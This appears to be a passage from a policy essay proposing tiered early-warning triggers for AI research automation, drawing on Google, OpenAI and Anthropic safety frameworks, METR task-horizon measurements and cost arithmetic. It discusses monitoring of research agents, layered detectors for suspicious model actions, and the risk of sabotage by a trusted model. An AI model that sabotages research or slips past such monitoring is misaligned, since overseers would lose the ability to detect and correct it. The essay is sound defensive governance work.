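A developer that wants early warning without mounting a full response each time can set several triggers and make the responses more demanding as the danger becomes more certain. Scientists and officials at Pinatubo did this when they raised the alert and widened the evacuation zone in stages. The AI frameworks contain parts of such a system, but none has a complete one for research automation.

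### Early levels in the current frameworks

Google's alert thresholds are meant to fire if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. That aim implies a simple rule:

alert threshold = critical level / growth expected before the next assessment

Suppose the critical level is twice the normal speed of progress and the next assessment is six months away. If the speed doubles every 18 months, it will grow by a factor of 1.26 before the assessment, so the alert should be set at about 1.6 times normal speed. If it doubles every nine months, the alert should be set at about 1.3 times. The alert therefore has to be lower when the speed grows faster, and Google's framework allows for that.

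When an alert fires, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will involve the safeguards for that level. But if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, Google may just update the alert threshold. A false alarm could then require little more than an investigation.

The alert also gives fairly little time, because it covers only the wait for the next assessment. If safeguards took another eight months to build, the alert in the 18-month example would have to drop from 1.6 to just under 1.2. The wait is also hard to predict, because Google ties its full assessments to external releases rather than fixed dates. Google also checks some versions during development, and those checks matter more for research automation because a model can speed up research inside the company before its release.

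Google's tracked levels are lower still. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; post updated April 2026) describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. When a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use, and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable. A tracked level requires no safety case and has no recommended security level, so reaching one requires much less of Google than reaching a critical level.

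OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is meant to start preparations for Critical, but OpenAI doesn't define the "significant progress" it wants to have made by then. A reasonable test would be whether OpenAI has defined the safeguards that Critical requires, a task the 2025 framework leaves for later.

OpenAI's experience in cybersecurity suggests that a developer can pass through an early capability level without preparing enough for the next one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that while the company's best models were at the High level, its monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs and did not cover all training and use of models with tools. When Astra possibly reached the Critical level, OpenAI had to extend the monitoring and rebuild parts of its research environment, which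 held up work. The comparison with AI research automation is imperfect because OpenAI's framework explicitly calls for early investment only for self-improvement, not for cybersecurity.

Anthropic has not added the earlier, lighter thresholds that its policy suggests for AI research, but it has a similar trigger for reporting. Its risk reports must cover any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That trigger depends on how staff use a model, which is much easier to observe than what the model could do.

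Anthropic's recommendations on misaligned models also become stricter in steps. While sabotage is merely plausible, a developer can give a fairly simple argument that its models lack the necessary abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should also draw on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about how the models behave. Requirements for research automation could increase in the same way.

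### Tripwires and levels of risk

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024) proposes criteria for choosing triggers. Karnofsky wrote it before he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He defines a "tripwire capability" as one that could lead to catastrophe and may call for difficult or costly precautions. If quick, cheap measures would be enough, he sees no need for a tripwire, because a developer can take them as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible.

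His own tripwire for AI research is high: AI must be able to do the equivalent of all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerate progress compared with 2022–2024. The tests provide the early warning. A "limit eval" is the hardest test a developer could in principle run within about a year. For research, it might involve projects that take months and a lot of computing power. The developer starts with cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. If a model fails these, it needs no further testing. Any model that passes the limit eval itself should be treated as possibly dangerous.

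Running the expensive test only after a model passes the cheap ones saves money while models are weak. It helps less once models pass all the cheap tests, as happened with Anthropic's automated research tasks in early 2026, because the developer then needs the expensive test just when it has the least time to run it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests a related approach, where developers make existing thresholds more practical by tracking the abilities that come before the dangerous one. For research automation, these might include designing a useful experiment or noticing that a result is wrong.

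Developers could also set levels by risk instead of ability. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, looked at the maximum risk other industries tolerate from accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. It ranged from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. They tentatively suggested that Anthropic put its ASL-4 level somewhere in that range and ASL-3 100 times lower. If ASL-4 began at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, ASL-3 would begin at 1 in a million. Both figures are for the risk before any safeguards.

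The time this spacing gives depends on how fast the risk grows. A hundredfold gap would last about 20 months if the risk doubled every three months, and about ten months if it doubled every six weeks.

This method is appealing because the spacing between levels relates directly to harm. But nobody can measure the risk from automated research finely enough to tell 1 in a million from 1 in 10,000. The levels also seem too low to be useful for this danger now, since anyone who puts the annual chance of catastrophe without safeguards at even 1% would conclude that AI passed both levels long ago.

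### Halting at a two-month task horizon

The LessWrong essay that criticises OpenAI's Critical level proposes halting development once a model's task horizon passes two months. That figure is based on roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept, and the essay acknowledges that it is somewhat arbitrary.

A task horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates the human time for each task and then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the curve is

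chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a two-month horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long, or about two weeks.

The essay expected horizons to double every 3.5 months and hoped this would leave about two years to prepare. That may be too generous. Two years fits a starting horizon of about 12 hours if two months means 1,460 hours on the clock. But METR's human times are for work, and two months of full-time work is only about 350 hours:

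| Horizon today | Time until it reaches 350 hours, if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 17 months |
| 40 hours (one working week) | 11 months |
| 175 hours (one working month) | 3.5 months |

The best models' current position on this scale is hard to pin down because the measurements are weakest for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, had measured human times for only five, and described its confidence intervals as still very wide. Testing for a two-month trigger would require many much longer tasks, and timing even one person on each would be slow and expensive.

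METR's regular updates cover public models, sometimes well after release, and may skip some. A trigger for research automation would have to cover internal models, since those are the ones speeding up the research.

Even an accurate horizon may be a poor guide to performance on real research. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark projections and OpenAI's internal work held, a model that completed two-week benchmark tasks 80% of the time might reach that rate only on internal tasks of two or three hours. Even with a smaller gap, halting research when the horizon reached two months would be prone to false alarms. The horizon seems better suited to triggering preparations, where a false alarm does less harm.

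### A three-step ladder

The earlier worked example can illustrate the benefit of a full ladder. With 16 months of baseline progress left and the pace of progress doubling every nine months, a 12-month response that began once the pace had doubled finished about six months too late.

Suppose the developer adds two lower triggers and a waiting period:

| Trigger | Action | Main cost | Time gained |
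|---|---|---|---|
| AI halves the human hours needed for a fixed set of 2024 research tasks | Monitor research agents, assess progress monthly, and agree on what later steps require | About 20% more computing for the work it monitors | 2.5 months |
| Measured progress reaches 1.4 times normal speed | Start building stronger security and containment | Perhaps 5–10% of staff | 4.5 months |
| Progress doubles, or the developer expects it to soon | Keep each new model out of AI research for 60 days while testing it; pause if precautions are not ready | Slower research and lost ground to rivals | About 2 months |

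The computing cost is OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring, and the staff cost is Anthropic's earlier estimate for ASL-3 security. Both are only rough guides because the developer in the example would be building something different.

The first step shortens the gap between assessments from three months to one and the decision from a month to two weeks. The second starts construction earlier, because progress reaches 1.4 times normal speed about four and a half months before it doubles. With both steps, the precautions are ready about five months after the doubling, a month before full replacement. Lifland estimates that the waiting period adds roughly two more months.

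Measurement error could use up most of this. If the developer's tests showed 1.4 only when progress had really doubled, the second step would gain nothing. The precautions would be about a month late even with the waiting period, and the developer would have to pause for longer.

The ladder's other advantage is that most false alarms stop at the lower steps. Suppose a needless response does 0.2 units of harm at the first step, 2 at the second and 10 at the third. In 100 periods with no real danger, the steps fire 40, 15 and 3 times:

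cost of the ladder = 40 × 0.2 + 15 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 68

cost of all three responses at the lowest trigger = 40 × 12.2 = 488

These numbers are invented, but the saving is large whenever the more burdensome response is much rarer than the lighter one. The steps also fit different levels of certainty. If each response prevented 20 units of harm when the danger was real, the decision rule would justify the first at a probability of about 1%, the second at 9% and the third at 33%.

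Anthropic has already passed the lower steps, since METR's main estimate for the company is 1.9 times normal speed. New triggers would now be useful for Anthropic only above doubling, such as one at three times normal speed. METR's estimate using models from all developers was 1.4, so some other companies may be near the second step.

### Where a ladder can fail

Low-effort responses may not save any time. Better logs do not make a data centre secure sooner, and in the example the time savings come from assessing more often and settling decisions in advance, not from monitoring. Monitoring is still worthwhile because sabotage by a trusted model could become possible before progress doubles, and monitoring may catch it straight away. A step should be dropped if it neither shortens the response nor protects against a present danger.

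Karnofsky's argument also gives a reason to doubt that the first step needs a trigger at all. Developers have no good reason to delay logging and advance planning. A trigger makes more sense for monitoring that takes a fifth more computing. OpenAI has also moved towards permanent requirements by proposing safety documentation at every level of capability. It treats a full safety case as a goal and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

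Staff may also come to treat a low step as routine. If every new model reaches High, the rating no longer prompts anyone to do anything new. That is harmless when the response is a standing precaution, such as security controls, but not when the step is meant to start preparations. It would help to tie the step to a task with a deadline, such as producing a tested design for the next level of security within three months. The step should also have its own action, since WHO's reviewers criticised the pandemic scale for having more phases than distinct responses.

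OpenAI's monitoring reduces the number of routine alarms that people see. Detectors that use little compute check each piece of text as the model generates it, and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators that examine the whole sequence of actions. The system pages staff about likely violations of critical security boundaries. A developer could similarly have a small team investigate low-level capability alerts and send only the serious ones to executives. Google's option of moving an alert threshold after a false alarm also limits routine alerts. But it could be used to suppress an inconvenient alert, so Google should publish each change and the reason for it.

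Fast progress creates a harder problem, because a model can pass several triggers between two assessments. In the worked example, the first two triggers are about two months apart. A developer that assessed its models every three months could find that both had been met, and one that waited six months could be almost at the third. Monthly assessments would mostly solve this at the speeds in the example. But if the speed doubled every three months, the first two triggers would be about three weeks apart, and a model could pass both between monthly assessments.

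The developer should make the steps cumulative, so that reaching a high one also triggers every lower response that isn't yet complete. It should also space the steps according to how long the responses take. For example, a step reached three weeks before a pause is too late to start construction that takes eight months. If no lower step would come early enough, the developer has to start the work without waiting for one or be ready to pause.

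A developer also has to keep its promise at the highest threshold, where the response is most burdensome. Karnofsky has become more sceptical of such promises, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Karnofsky now regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake. That objection applies much less to lower thresholds, because a company can promise to monitor its agents or start a security project without giving rivals much of an advantage, even if it keeps some discretion over a long pause.

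Developers could make the top step less burdensome by agreeing to move up together. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligent systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. There may be little time to agree, since Jakub Pachocki has warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027 (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). A shared scale, such as the perplexity measure Pachocki proposed, would make it harder for one company to change where its own steps fall. But the companies would still need a separate trigger based on how much of their research AI is doing.
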